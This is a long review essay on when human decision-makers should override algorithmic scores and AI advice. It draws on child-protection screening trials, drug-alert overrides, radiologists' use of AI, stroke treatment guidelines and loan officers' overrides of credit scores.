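*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how the hotline works. When a teacher, doctor or relative reports a family, state law requires an investigation if the allegation meets the legal definition of abuse. About 85% of reports allege something else, mostly neglect. For these, a call screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor reviews the recommendation. Screeners send about 44% of these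 reports to an investigator, who visits the home. The investigator may close the case, arrange services for the family or, in the worst cases, ask a court to remove the child. A wrong screening decision may leave a child in danger or put a family through an unnecessary investigation.

In August 2016 the county gave its screeners the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool uses county records on everyone named in the report, such as earlier reports, court cases and time in jail, to calculate a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The screener sees only the highest score in the household. The first version used the higher of two predictions, that somebody would report the child again or that a court would remove the child from home. The county later dropped the prediction of another report. Its human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child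 Welfare* (2024) that a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

Screeners can look up the records behind the score, though they may not have time to read hundreds of entries. They also know what the caller said. A caller might say that a violent former partner moved back in this morning, which no database would show yet. Screeners and supervisors told Rittenhouse and colleagues that they judge a child's safety mainly from the child's age and the allegation.

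The tool showed no score for the 7.5% of reports with too little data, so screeners decided those without one. The county put a flag it called "mandatory" on the highest-risk reports, which a screener could close only with a supervisor's approval.

### A fault that displayed the wrong scores

The faulty database queries had returned zeros in place of true values, which gave De-Arteaga and colleagues a natural experiment. They could recalculate the score each screener should have seen and compare it with the score shown. Their data covered 11,802 reports that had a score and left the screener a choice.

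Suppose two families both have a displayed score of 13, but the second family's score should have been 18. A screener who followed only the score would treat them alike. In practice, among cases displayed as 11 to 15, screeners sent almost 60% of those whose risk the tool had understated for investigation, and about 30% of the others. Investigators, who do not see the score, then accepted more than half of the cases with understated risk for services, compared with 15% of the others. That is encouraging, but this outcome is known only for the families whom screeners chose to investigate.

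Screeners were worse at noticing overstated risk, except among the highest displayed scores. They overrode mistaken mandatory flags more often than correct ones, but they still sent 57% of the mistakenly flagged cases for investigation, compared with 66% of all flagged cases. The approval rule may have contributed, since it made a flagged case harder to close than to investigate.

Screeners did take the tool into account to some extent. De-Arteaga and colleagues, in a later and more careful analysis of the same fault, found that the share of cases screeners sent on rose from 65% before the county had the tool to 77% afterwards among cases that qualified for a flag, and fell from 61% to 49% among all others.

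This is better evidence for human judgement than the bail study, but it is only partly about facts missing from the tool's inputs. If the tool counted no earlier reports and a screener found four in the file, she was correcting a wrong input. The study can't separate what screeners read in the records from what they heard on the telephone.

It also measures screeners' decisions against the tool's own corrected score. Suppose a family's corrected score is 19, but the screener learns from the call that the only dangerous adult has moved abroad. If she closes the case, the comparison counts this against her, even though she may be right.

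The later analysis also points out that the fault did not affect cases at random. It found that, among reports with the same corrected score and the same kinds of allegation, the odds that a screener would investigate were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct. If screeners had only corrected for the error, they would have treated both groups alike. The cases with understated scores probably differed in some other way that worried screeners, perhaps because an error that replaces counts with zeros lowers the score most for families with long records.

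The same analysis found a slight automation bias with the flags. A mistaken flag roughly doubled the odds of an investigation, but the true effect could be anything from no increase to a fourfold one. Investigations that followed a mistaken flag were also much less likely to lead to services.

Screeners in this period had learned the job before the tool existed, so they were used to reading the records themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who have always worked with a score would catch as many errors.

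### A trial in which the score left out the call

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tests the role of outside facts more directly. The trial ran in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. A hotline worker writes down the allegation, and on the next weekday morning a team of about five social workers reads it aloud and decides whether to investigate. Discussions average about 20 minutes.

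The Colorado score also runs from 1 to 20 and predicts whether a court will remove the child within two years. The chance is below 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. The new allegation is not an input, because the text of incoming reports never reaches the state servers that calculate the score. So in every case the team knew at least one important fact that the score left out, and was aware of this. Its training covered cases in which the allegation should decide whether to investigate. State law requires an investigation when a caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, even if the child has no history. The team should not investigate when the caller describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect, even if the child has a long history and a high score.

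The researchers randomly assigned each family to one of two groups the first time it appeared. Teams could look up scores for families in only one group. They were free to ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. The researchers then used statewide hospital records to follow every child in both groups, whether or not anyone had investigated, which avoids the problem of selective labels.

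Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time, so this result alone is not conclusive. An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations, and chance would produce a change at least that large about 5% of the time. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance but not how to combine them, though other ways of combining them gave similar results. The share of children with the worst hospital records fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%, but Grimon and Mills had not planned that comparison.

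Two checks make the result more believable. The total number of hospital visits hardly changed, so families were probably not avoiding hospitals. And for about 11% of the children in the group with scores, a temporary fault stopped the team from seeing the score when they tried to. Those children did no better than the other group. But programming errors disrupted the random assignment, and 80 children switched groups during the trial. On the most pessimistic assumption about those 80, the effect on the index shrinks by a fifth and is no longer statistically significant.

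### How a score could help people who did not follow it

Teams investigated about 30% of children whether or not they could see the score. More surprisingly, seeing the score did not make them more likely to investigate high-scoring children. With or without it, they investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate.

The teams with scores did, however, choose different children to investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in the group with scores, compared with 6% in the other group. Among children the teams decided not to investigate, those in the group with scores later suffered somewhat less harm, which suggests that the teams with scores missed fewer children in danger.

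Grimon and Mills think the score let teams spend more of the discussion on what the caller had said and whether anything had changed, because it summarized a family history that they would otherwise have had to piece together from scattered records. The teams' notes give some support to this. The share of notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose from 59% to about 63%, and the share with words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate" rose from 65% to about 69%. The benefits were also concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the team had written "unclear" or a question mark.

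I find this explanation plausible, but the changes in the notes are small. A model that used the topics of the notes to predict whether a team had seen the score did only slightly better than chance. Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that seeing any number would have reminded teams to think about family history.

The notes are the most direct evidence of what the workers knew. In two cases, they show teams using facts that the score left out. One team chose a high-priority investigation after noting "Firearms in the home and possibly loaded and unlocked" and a report that someone had threatened to kill a member of the household. Another team closed a case involving children who had scored 8, 2 and 1, with an offer of voluntary help, because the family had already gone to a crisis centre and nobody had reported marks or bruises.

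Such facts do not always make a decision look sound. A third team noted a concern that somebody had been thrown down the stairs, that there was "no fear of going home" and that it should keep the family's "cultural situation" in mind. It sent an informal visitor instead of an investigator. The absence of fear is weak evidence that a child is safe, and a worker who relied on it would be making the kind of override Meehl distrusted. The published notes are only extracts, however, so the team may have had good reasons for its decision.

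A high score may also be a poor reason for another investigation. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already had an investigation in the previous year, and one more might have achieved little. As in the Utah bail trial, the risk that something will go wrong is different from the good an intervention would do. A worker who hears that a family's circumstances have just changed may have a better idea of how much good an investigation would do.

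### Would the score have done better alone?

Grimon and Mills could not run a trial in which decisions were based on the score alone, because state law requires investigations of some low-scoring children and prohibits them for some high-scoring ones. Instead, they took the children whose teams had not been shown a score, ranked them by the scores the tool had calculated, and imagined that the county had investigated the top 30%.

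For some children the ranking matched the team's decision, so the real outcome was already known. For children whom the team investigated but who would have been skipped under the ranking, Grimon and Mills assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm, which favors the score. For children who would have been investigated only under the ranking, they tried a range of assumptions about how much an investigation would help.

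On realistic assumptions, teams with the score did slightly better than the score alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The abstract's claim that people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation is therefore stronger than this comparison supports. Still, roughly matching the score alone is a good result for the teams, because the assumptions were so generous to the score.

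A less drastic option would be to require an investigation above some score, as Allegheny's flag nearly does. Without the score, teams had closed the cases of some top-scoring children who later came to serious harm. The children with a score of 20 whom they did not investigate were almost 0.6 standard deviations worse than average on the hospital index, compared with only 0.1 when teams could see the score. The difference is only borderline significant, but it suggests that a compulsory rule would have caught few extra children once teams could see the score.

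### The Northampton trial

A second trial, of similar size, covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomly varied whether supervisors received a risk score with the usual case records. The supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny and, like the Colorado teams, had the final say.

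In both trials, giving people a score seems to have helped children, and neither trial found evidence of wider racial gaps. In Northampton, as one would expect, children at the highest predicted risk became more likely to enter foster care or receive services when supervisors had the score, and little changed for the others. In Colorado, teams did not direct more investigations or other services towards high-scoring children. Baron and colleagues therefore support the simpler idea that a score helps people find the riskiest cases, but their main results don't show that it helps people use facts outside the score.

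The trials also differ in how they measured success. Northampton saw fewer new reports of maltreatment. Colorado had about 5% fewer, which could easily be chance, and its clearest improvements were in hospital records. Reports may fall only because a child has entered foster care and no longer lives with the people callers would report, and hospital records miss any harm that nobody treats. Colorado found no significant change in foster care either, but so few children entered it that the trial would probably have missed even a sizeable effect.

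### Does discretion let in racial bias?

Letting workers act on what they hear also lets them act on prejudice. Race is not an input to the Allegheny score, but screeners can often learn a child's race from the caller or the records. Before the county had the tool, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to send on a report that involved a Black child than one that involved only white children. Even among reports with the same score and similar allegations, the gap was about six points.

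Rittenhouse and colleagues studied almost 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019 and found that the tool cut the six-point racial gap roughly in half. The reduction was largest where screeners had the least freedom. Among cases that scored 18 to 20, most of which needed a supervisor's approval to close, the gap fell by six points, or about two-thirds. The gap across all cases partly returned in later years, but the reduction among the highest scores lasted. Differences between individual screeners also narrowed.

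This is evidence for limiting discretion, with some reservations. The study compares the years before and after the tool was introduced, so another change in 2016 could have contributed, though the researchers know of none. Two of the three researchers built the tool under contract to the county and disclose an interest in a company that does similar work. The later analysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues found no change in racial disparities after the tool was introduced, but it used fewer than a third as many reports, so it could more easily have missed a change of three points.

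That analysis also found that screeners' decisions produced much smaller disparities than the score alone would have. This is compatible with the first result, because screeners with a score can be fairer than both screeners without one and the score by itself.

The Colorado trial offers similar evidence. Among children with below-average scores, teams without the score were over 40 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. When teams could see the score, the gap almost disappeared. But following the score alone would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families than the teams chose by themselves. The results for Black children come from only 170 children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared. Gaps in harm to children also seemed to shrink, but not by a statistically significant amount. An earlier draft reported a highly significant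 result because of a software error.

A smaller gap is not necessarily good news. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR, 2019) campaigns against what it sees as needless intervention in families. It argues that anyone who claims success because more white children are now investigated, rather than because fewer Black children are, is "missing the point". The data from Allegheny suggest that an increase in investigations of white children is part of what narrowed the gap there. The tool seems to have led to investigations of more white families whose children were at high risk of removal, and investigations of high-scoring families became more common overall.

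Whether that is an improvement depends on what the extra investigations achieved. Within six months of a screener closing a report, courts removed a child in 1.2% of all cases involving white children, down from 1.5% before the tool. For Black children, the figure fell from 3.0% to 2.7%. Rittenhouse and colleagues take this to mean that screeners were missing fewer children in danger. But they treat removal as proof of danger, and if courts and caseworkers are too quick to remove Black children, the measure has the same bias. Hospital records avoid this problem, but the Colorado trial included too few Black children to settle the question.

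## Medicine: overridden drug alerts and doctors misled by wrong advice

Like hotline workers, doctors know things that their software does not use, because they talk to patients, examine them and remember how earlier treatment went. Medicine also offers evidence that is hard to get in other fields. Reviewers can check individual overrides against a patient's chart, and researchers can deliberately give doctors wrong advice and see who follows it. Doctors have a decisive fact quite often, but they also dismiss good warnings and accept bad advice.

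### How often doctors override drug alerts

When a doctor orders a drug by computer, software checks the order against the patient's record and a set of rules. It shows an alert if, for example, the drug might interact with another the patient takes, the dose looks too high for the patient's kidneys, or the record lists an allergy to the drug. An alert is a very simple score, and a doctor overrides it by ordering the drug anyway.

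Doctors override most alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies with override rates from 46% to 96%. For drug interaction alerts, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, estimate an average of 80%, while *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) gives 90%. Rates vary so much between hospitals that neither average is a good guide to the rate at a particular hospital.

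*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals where doctors overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts. The software produced 323 alerts per 100 drugs ordered for inpatients, too many for anyone to think carefully about each one.

### One allergy alert, worked through

Suppose a woman's record lists an allergy to morphine, which once made her itch, and her doctor orders codeine. An alert appears because the two drugs belong to the same class. The alert's rule has no input for earlier doses, but the doctor knows that she took codeine last winter, after the allergy went into her record, and had no reaction.

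As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 patients trigger the alert and 50 of them would react to codeine. Five of those 50, and 500 of the other 950, have taken codeine without trouble since the allergy was recorded. Of the 505 patients who have done so, 5 would react, or about 1%. Of the other 495, 45 would react, or about 9%. The doctor should usually override the alert for the first group and take it more seriously for the second.

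An earlier dose does not always show that a drug is safe for the patient. If the recorded allergy is to the same drug, a dose given before the allergy was recorded may have caused the reaction. A patient may also have received a drug without tolerating it. Poly and colleagues describe a doctor who overrode an alert about the antibiotic vancomycin because the patient had supposedly taken it before without a reaction. The patient then developed a patchy rash.

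Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, checked whether patients had previously received the drugs that triggered 101,492 allergy alerts at a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, in 2023. In 70% of cases the patient had, and in 52% they had received the drug after the allergy was recorded. Only about 10% of alerts were for the exact drug listed as an allergy; the rest were for related drugs. Clinicians therefore had a good justification available for many overrides.

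Whether a patient has taken a drug before should help separate safer orders from riskier ones, but it seems to have made almost no difference to what the doctors did. They overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when the hospital had no record of an earlier dose. Even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, they overrode 98.5%. Some patients without a recorded dose may have taken the drug elsewhere, and many alerts about related drugs were probably harmless.

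The reasons doctors logged are little help in finding out why they overrode the alerts. The most common was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", but doctors at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often pick a meaningless reason, such as the default, because they expect the alert to be false.

The decisive fact here is often already in the hospital's computer. Designers could add it to the rule, much as Meehl proposed with his stop items. Masud and colleagues think this might safely remove between 52% and 70% of the alerts, but they warn that if doctors gave the earlier doses after dismissing alerts without reading them, those doses are poor evidence that anyone had judged the drug safe.

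### What reviewers conclude from the charts

In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists, doctors or nurses read patients' charts and judged whether each override was appropriate. They judged at least 83% of allergy alert overrides appropriate. Across studies, the share judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 84% for drug interaction alerts and from 12% to 87.5% for kidney alerts.

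A doctor who knows that a patient's low kidney reading is temporary has a good reason to override a kidney alert and keep prescribing the drug. But reviewers found no such reason for most of the overrides in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*. They approved of only 85 of 289, and in most of those 85 the patient's kidney function had dipped or fluctuated below the rule's threshold.

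Doctors who frequently override drug alerts may be right to do so in many cases. For *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, researchers reviewed eight overrides of interaction alerts by each of the 62 primary-care prescribers with the highest override rates. They judged 68% of the 496 overrides appropriate. The others exposed patients to dangers such as sharp falls in blood pressure.

Chart reviews can miss outside facts that justified an override, because reviewers can't credit a doctor with knowing something nobody wrote down. The reviews may also be too generous. "Will monitor" is a common reason for an override and often counts as a good one, but Poly and colleagues found no confirmation that doctors had monitored the patients.

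Still, the reviewers' judgements correspond to what happened to patients. In an intensive-care study that Poly and colleagues describe, there were 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Hindsight may explain part of the gap, because reviewers who could see from the chart that a patient had come to harm might have judged the override more harshly.

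Even a small share of inappropriate overrides can cause many injuries. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that American clinicians dismissed 57.6 million drug alerts in 2014. An estimated 5.5 million of those dismissals were inappropriate and led to roughly 197,000 drug injuries.

### How false alarms lead doctors to dismiss true ones

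Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts after receiving too many, especially useless ones. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, show why alert fatigue is hard to notice. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 alerts from the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul and judged only 28 relevant to the patient. Doctors followed 13 of these and wrongly dismissed 15. Of the 354 irrelevant alerts, doctors rightly dismissed 340 and responded badly to 8. The reviewers could not decide about the other 6.

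The doctors therefore responded correctly to 353 alerts, or 92%, but a doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have been right 354 times. Overall accuracy is almost useless here because the few relevant alerts hardly affect it. The share of relevant alerts may be higher across the hospital, since Park and colleagues chose the kinds of alert that doctors overrode most often. The reviewers agreed only moderately about which alerts were relevant, and less about which responses were right.

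Wang and colleagues tried to measure how dismissing alerts becomes a habit. They studied a reminder to check whether hospital patients still needed a urinary catheter, and gave each doctor a habit strength between 0 and 1, updated after every alert:

new habit = old habit + rate × (action − old habit)

The action is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 if not, and the rate sets how fast habits form. At a rate of 0.1, a habit that starts at 0 rises to 0.1 after one dismissal, 0.19 after two and 0.65 after ten. If the doctor then responds properly to one alert, the habit falls only to 0.59, which is still higher than it was after eight dismissals.

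Doctors dismissed 91% of the 66,049 reminders, and dismissed 73% of them in under three seconds. The average response took 5.9 seconds at a doctor's first reminder and 2.4 seconds at the sixtieth. When a doctor's habit strength was one standard deviation higher, the odds of dismissing the next reminder were 64% to 81% higher. But the reminder reappeared whenever a doctor opened the record, until somebody dealt with it, so each patient triggered about 35. A doctor who had already decided the catheter should stay might sensibly dismiss the reminder, and the formula would count this as habit.

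The number of alerts and how often they repeat seem to affect overrides more than an alert's age does. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, followed 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. But acceptance of six new reminders did not decline steadily after their launch, although it would have if doctors had simply got used to them. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* reports that overrides at the Seoul hospital did increase over 18 months, and most among doctors who received the most alerts.

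That earlier study put the hospital's override rate at 61.9%, while Park and colleagues found 92.9%. The later sample contained the most frequently overridden alerts, but the researchers also found that some doctors cancelled an order when the alert appeared and then placed it again within 48 hours. The computer log had counted those alerts as successes.

### A trial of an alert that doctors could hardly override

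If doctors dismiss true warnings, a hospital could make the warnings harder to dismiss. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial of this with 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners in Philadelphia. The alert concerned warfarin, a blood thinner, and an antibiotic that makes warfarin much more likely to cause bleeding. For half the clinicians, the computer blocked orders combining the two. They could get round the block only by telephoning the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. For the other half, the existing policy continued, and a pharmacist telephoned to warn them.

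The block made clinicians less likely to reorder the drug. They did not reorder it within ten minutes after 57% of alerts, compared with 13.5% of equivalent cases in the other group. But four of the 52 patients whose orders triggered the block got a drug they needed late or not at all. Two needed the antibiotic and two needed warfarin, and the delays lasted up to three days.

The researchers found no harm in the four patients' records, but the hospital's ethics board stopped the trial early. The board had originally doubted whether it was ethical to deny the block to the comparison group. The trial did not establish whether the block prevented more harm than it caused, because nobody had yet counted the bleeds among patients who received both drugs. It does show the drawback of a rule with too few exceptions. The designers had included one exception, for pneumonia, which clinicians used only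 seven times.

### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

Drug alerts are mostly wrong about the individual patient, so doctors unsurprisingly ignore them. Radiologists now get much more accurate advice from AI systems, but they often use it poorly.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment in which professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays. They saw the image alone or with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI did not use the history, so the experiment separates the value of facts outside the model from the value of the model's output.

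The clinical history improved the radiologists' performance on average, but the AI's predictions did not. This is unusually direct evidence that outside facts help experts, because the experimenters decided who received the history. The radiologists also wasted useful information from the AI. Agarwal and colleagues trace this to the radiologists giving the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treating them as statistically independent of their own information.

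Suppose 1,000 people have X-rays and 100 of them have pneumonia. A radiologist reading the images alone flags 60 of the 100 and mistakenly flags 90 of the 900 healthy people. If she flags someone, the chance of pneumonia is 60 out of 150, or 40%. Suppose the AI is equally accurate and flags the same person. How much surer should she be?

If the radiologist and the AI made mistakes independently, both would flag 60% of 60% of the sick people, which is 36, and 10% of 10% of the healthy ones, which is 9. The chance of pneumonia would then be 36 out of 45, or 80%. But both are looking at the same picture, so a harmless shadow that misleads one may well mislead the other. If they both flag 50 of the sick people and 60 of the healthy ones, the chance is only 50 out of 110, or 45%. In that case, the radiologist should raise her estimate from 40% to 45% when the AI agrees with her, but she would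 raise it to 80% if she treated the AI's result as independent evidence.

Disagreement is more informative in this example. If the radiologist flags an image and the AI doesn't, 10 sick people and 30 healthy ones remain, so the chance of pneumonia falls from 40% to 25%. A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight will keep her estimate close to 40%. The two errors can partly cancel when she and the AI agree, but not reliably enough for the advice to help.

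A fever in the clinical history can add information that neither the radiologist nor the AI could get from the image.

Other experiments also find that people give AI advice too little weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports this in a study of how people change their beliefs after an AI recommendation. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* and concluded that people underweighted the AI's advice more because they were overconfident in their own information than because they distrusted the AI.

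### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

People who give AI advice too little weight on average may still follow it when it is wrong. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the radiology experimenters, described the profession as "stuck between distrust and dependence" in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the clearest evidence of dependence, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories for suspicion of cancer. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

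| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists were trained to read the image in front of them, so they had the evidence to reject a wrong suggestion. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right after bad advice.

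The inexperienced readers also rejected good advice, so the same people can make both kinds of error during the same task. At the rates in the table, they would get about 62% of the last 40 mammograms right, while somebody who copied every suggestion would get 70%. The very experienced readers would get about 71%, barely better than copying.

The experiment probably exaggerates how often automation bias causes mistakes in clinics. An AI product that was wrong about 12 of 40 mammograms would be a poor one, and the ten correct suggestions at the start encouraged unwarranted trust. The table also has no results for readers working without suggestions, so part of each gap may come from correct advice helping rather than wrong advice hurting. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that included this baseline. Compared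 with no advice, correct AI advice made them far more likely to be right, and wrong advice made them less accurate. The review adds that showing people the AI's reasons does not reliably stop wrong advice from misleading them and sometimes makes them trust it more.

Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell growing trust from growing complacency. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced an AI tool for finding blood clots in the lungs. Over more than 100,000 scans, radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year only 12%.

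The radiologists may have learned that the tool was usually right, or stopped checking it so carefully. Each radiologist's monthly volume of scans nearly doubled over the period, which would give them a reason to check less. Patients' death rates did not change, which is reassuring, but death is a crude measure of whether radiologists missed clots or reported ones that weren't there. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots and others almost none, so they can't all have been using the tool well.

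### Doctors and language models

Language models such as ChatGPT can discuss a whole case, so a doctor can tell them facts that a fixed score would leave out, but the doctor may not use their answers well. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for doctors with a language model and 74% for those with only the usual reference sources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

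Doctors with the model therefore got little of the available benefit. They may have dismissed its good suggestions or asked it the wrong questions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* identifies the model as GPT-4 and notes that a later trial, in which patient information arrived in stages, did find a modest improvement. It also cites other work in which doctors seemed to benefit more after training in how to use AI.

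The written cases gave the model and the doctors the same facts, so this comparison doesn't show how the model would do with a real patient whose doctor had noticed something missing from its inputs. The doctors had no extra information that could explain why they failed to gain from the model.

Doctors also accept wrong answers from language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used an advanced model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more hopeful result from a trial of a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's report from those of doctors who had not. This is some evidence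 that the doctors did not copy the report wholesale, but it does not show how they would have reacted to a report with a serious mistake in it.

### Departures from guidelines on strokes

Doctors also override written guidelines, and in this case researchers can examine whether the exceptions went to the right patients. *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2022) studies treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that makes strokes about five times as likely. Warfarin cuts the risk of stroke by 68% on average but more than doubles the risk of major bleeding.

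According to guidelines, doctors should base the decision on CHADS2, a score for stroke risk. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke. A 78-year-old with high blood pressure and a past stroke scores four out of six. The score leaves out many things that might matter, such as whether the patient often falls, bleeds easily or forgets to take pills.

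The data cover 113,000 newly diagnosed patients and nearly 5,800 doctors in the US veterans' health system between 2002 and 2013. The researchers took each doctor's first mention of CHADS2 in clinical notes as the date the doctor learned about it. Before that, doctors treated about half their patients, whatever the score. Afterwards, the share of low-scoring patients who received a prescription fell by 4.9 percentage points, and the share of high-scoring patients who did rose by 1.6 points. Doctors still departed from the guideline in over 40% of cases.

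Abaluck and colleagues tested whether those departures reflected better knowledge of the patients. They pooled data from eight randomised trials and used machine learning to estimate how much warfarin would help different kinds of patient, based on facts outside CHADS2 as well as those in it. Warfarin prevented about twice as many strokes among patients near the top of the range of estimated benefit as among those near the bottom, and CHADS2 captured roughly half of the variation. If doctors were spotting patients whom the score misjudged, their prescriptions should have followed the rest of the variation. Instead, the doctors allocated warfarin about as well as if they had chosen patients at random.

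The abstract's figure that stricter adherence "could prevent 22% more strokes" assumes that doctors follow an improved guideline, one that uses all the findings from the machine-learning model, and cause the same number of bleeds. Giving the same number of prescriptions to the patients with the highest CHADS2 scores would prevent 14% more strokes, which is still a large gain for a score with five inputs.

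This method can only test recorded facts. Abaluck and colleagues therefore added information that predicts falls, bleeding and whether patients take their medicine, but it explained very little about which patients doctors treated. A rarer fact could still be decisive, such as a patient having just refused the regular blood tests that warfarin requires. But such facts would have to be very common to explain most of the departures. If such a fact applied to 5 patients in 100 and their doctors were right about all 5, at least 35 of the roughly 40 departures would remain unexplained.

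### What doctors do for their own families

*A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues, 2022) offers some support for doctors who depart from guidelines. The study used Swedish records to compare how closely people followed 63 guidelines on medicines. Treatment followed the guidelines 54.4% of the time among patients without a doctor in the family, and the rate was 3.8 percentage points lower among similar patients who were doctors or their close relatives.

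Doctors want good treatment for their families and know how to get it. If people departed from guidelines mainly because they didn't know or understand them, doctors' families should have followed them more closely than other patients did, but they followed them less closely. Finkelstein and colleagues also found that the gap was larger where the medical case for a guideline was weaker, which suggests that doctors were using some judgement about which guidelines to ignore.

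The Swedish study does not show whether that judgement was good because, as Abaluck and colleagues point out, it does not directly link departures from guidelines to patients' health. A doctor can believe that his mother is an exception and be wrong, just as Meehl's clinicians were about their clients. Both studies suggest that teaching doctors the guidelines would not be enough. In a simulation by Abaluck and colleagues, making every doctor aware of CHADS2 increased the number of strokes prevented per bleed by only 1%.

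## Credit: loan officers' overrides and European law on credit scores

A lender that departs from a credit score learns whether the borrower repays, provided that it makes the loan, whereas a doctor who departs from a guideline may never learn whether the patient would have had a stroke anyway. The lender also loses money on its mistakes, which gives it a good reason to find out which overrides work.

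### How a score becomes a yes or a no

*Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's manual for bank examiners, explains how developers build a credit score. They take a sample of past customers, normally at least 1,000 who paid as agreed and 1,000 who did not, and look for facts that distinguish the two groups. Common ones are payment record, existing debts, time with the current employer and type of home. Each fact about an applicant earns points, and the total is the score.

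The lender then chooses a cut-off and normally lends only to people who score at or above it. The right cut-off depends on the risk of default and on how much the lender earns from a repaid loan and loses on a default. Suppose it earns $500 on each repaid loan and loses $4,500 on each default. The earnings from nine repaid loans cover the loss from one default, so the lender breaks even on a group in which 10% default. It should set the cut-off at the score where about one applicant in ten would default.

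In an invented example, the cut-off for a loan is 100 points. Maria, a newly qualified nurse, gets 60 points for a clean payment record, 15 for her income, 10 for renting and 5 for less than a year in her current job. Her total is 90, and 15% of people with that score default. But she has signed a contract for a hospital job that starts in three weeks and pays twice as much. Paul gets 60 points for his payment record, 20 for his income, 25 for owning his home and 30 for twelve years at the same factory. His total is 135, and only 2% of people with that score default. But the loan officer knows that the factory will close in May.

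A loan officer makes a low-side override by approving an applicant who scored below the cut-off, such as Maria, and a high-side override by refusing one who scored at or above it, such as Paul. "Low" and "high" refer to the applicant's score.

Both facts are easy to check, but Paul's must be stronger evidence to justify an override. By the same arithmetic as for Meehl's professor, Maria's contract justifies a loan if such contracts are less than 0.63 times as common among people with her score who default as among those who repay. This is a weak requirement because she is close to the cut-off. The closure justifies refusing Paul only if such closures are more than 5.4 times as common among people with his score who default than among those who repay. Perhaps they are, but Paul may have savings or another job lined up, so a careful officer would ask him. He still passes with 105 points if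 we take away the 30 for the job he is about to lose, but he fails if we also take away the 20 for his income.

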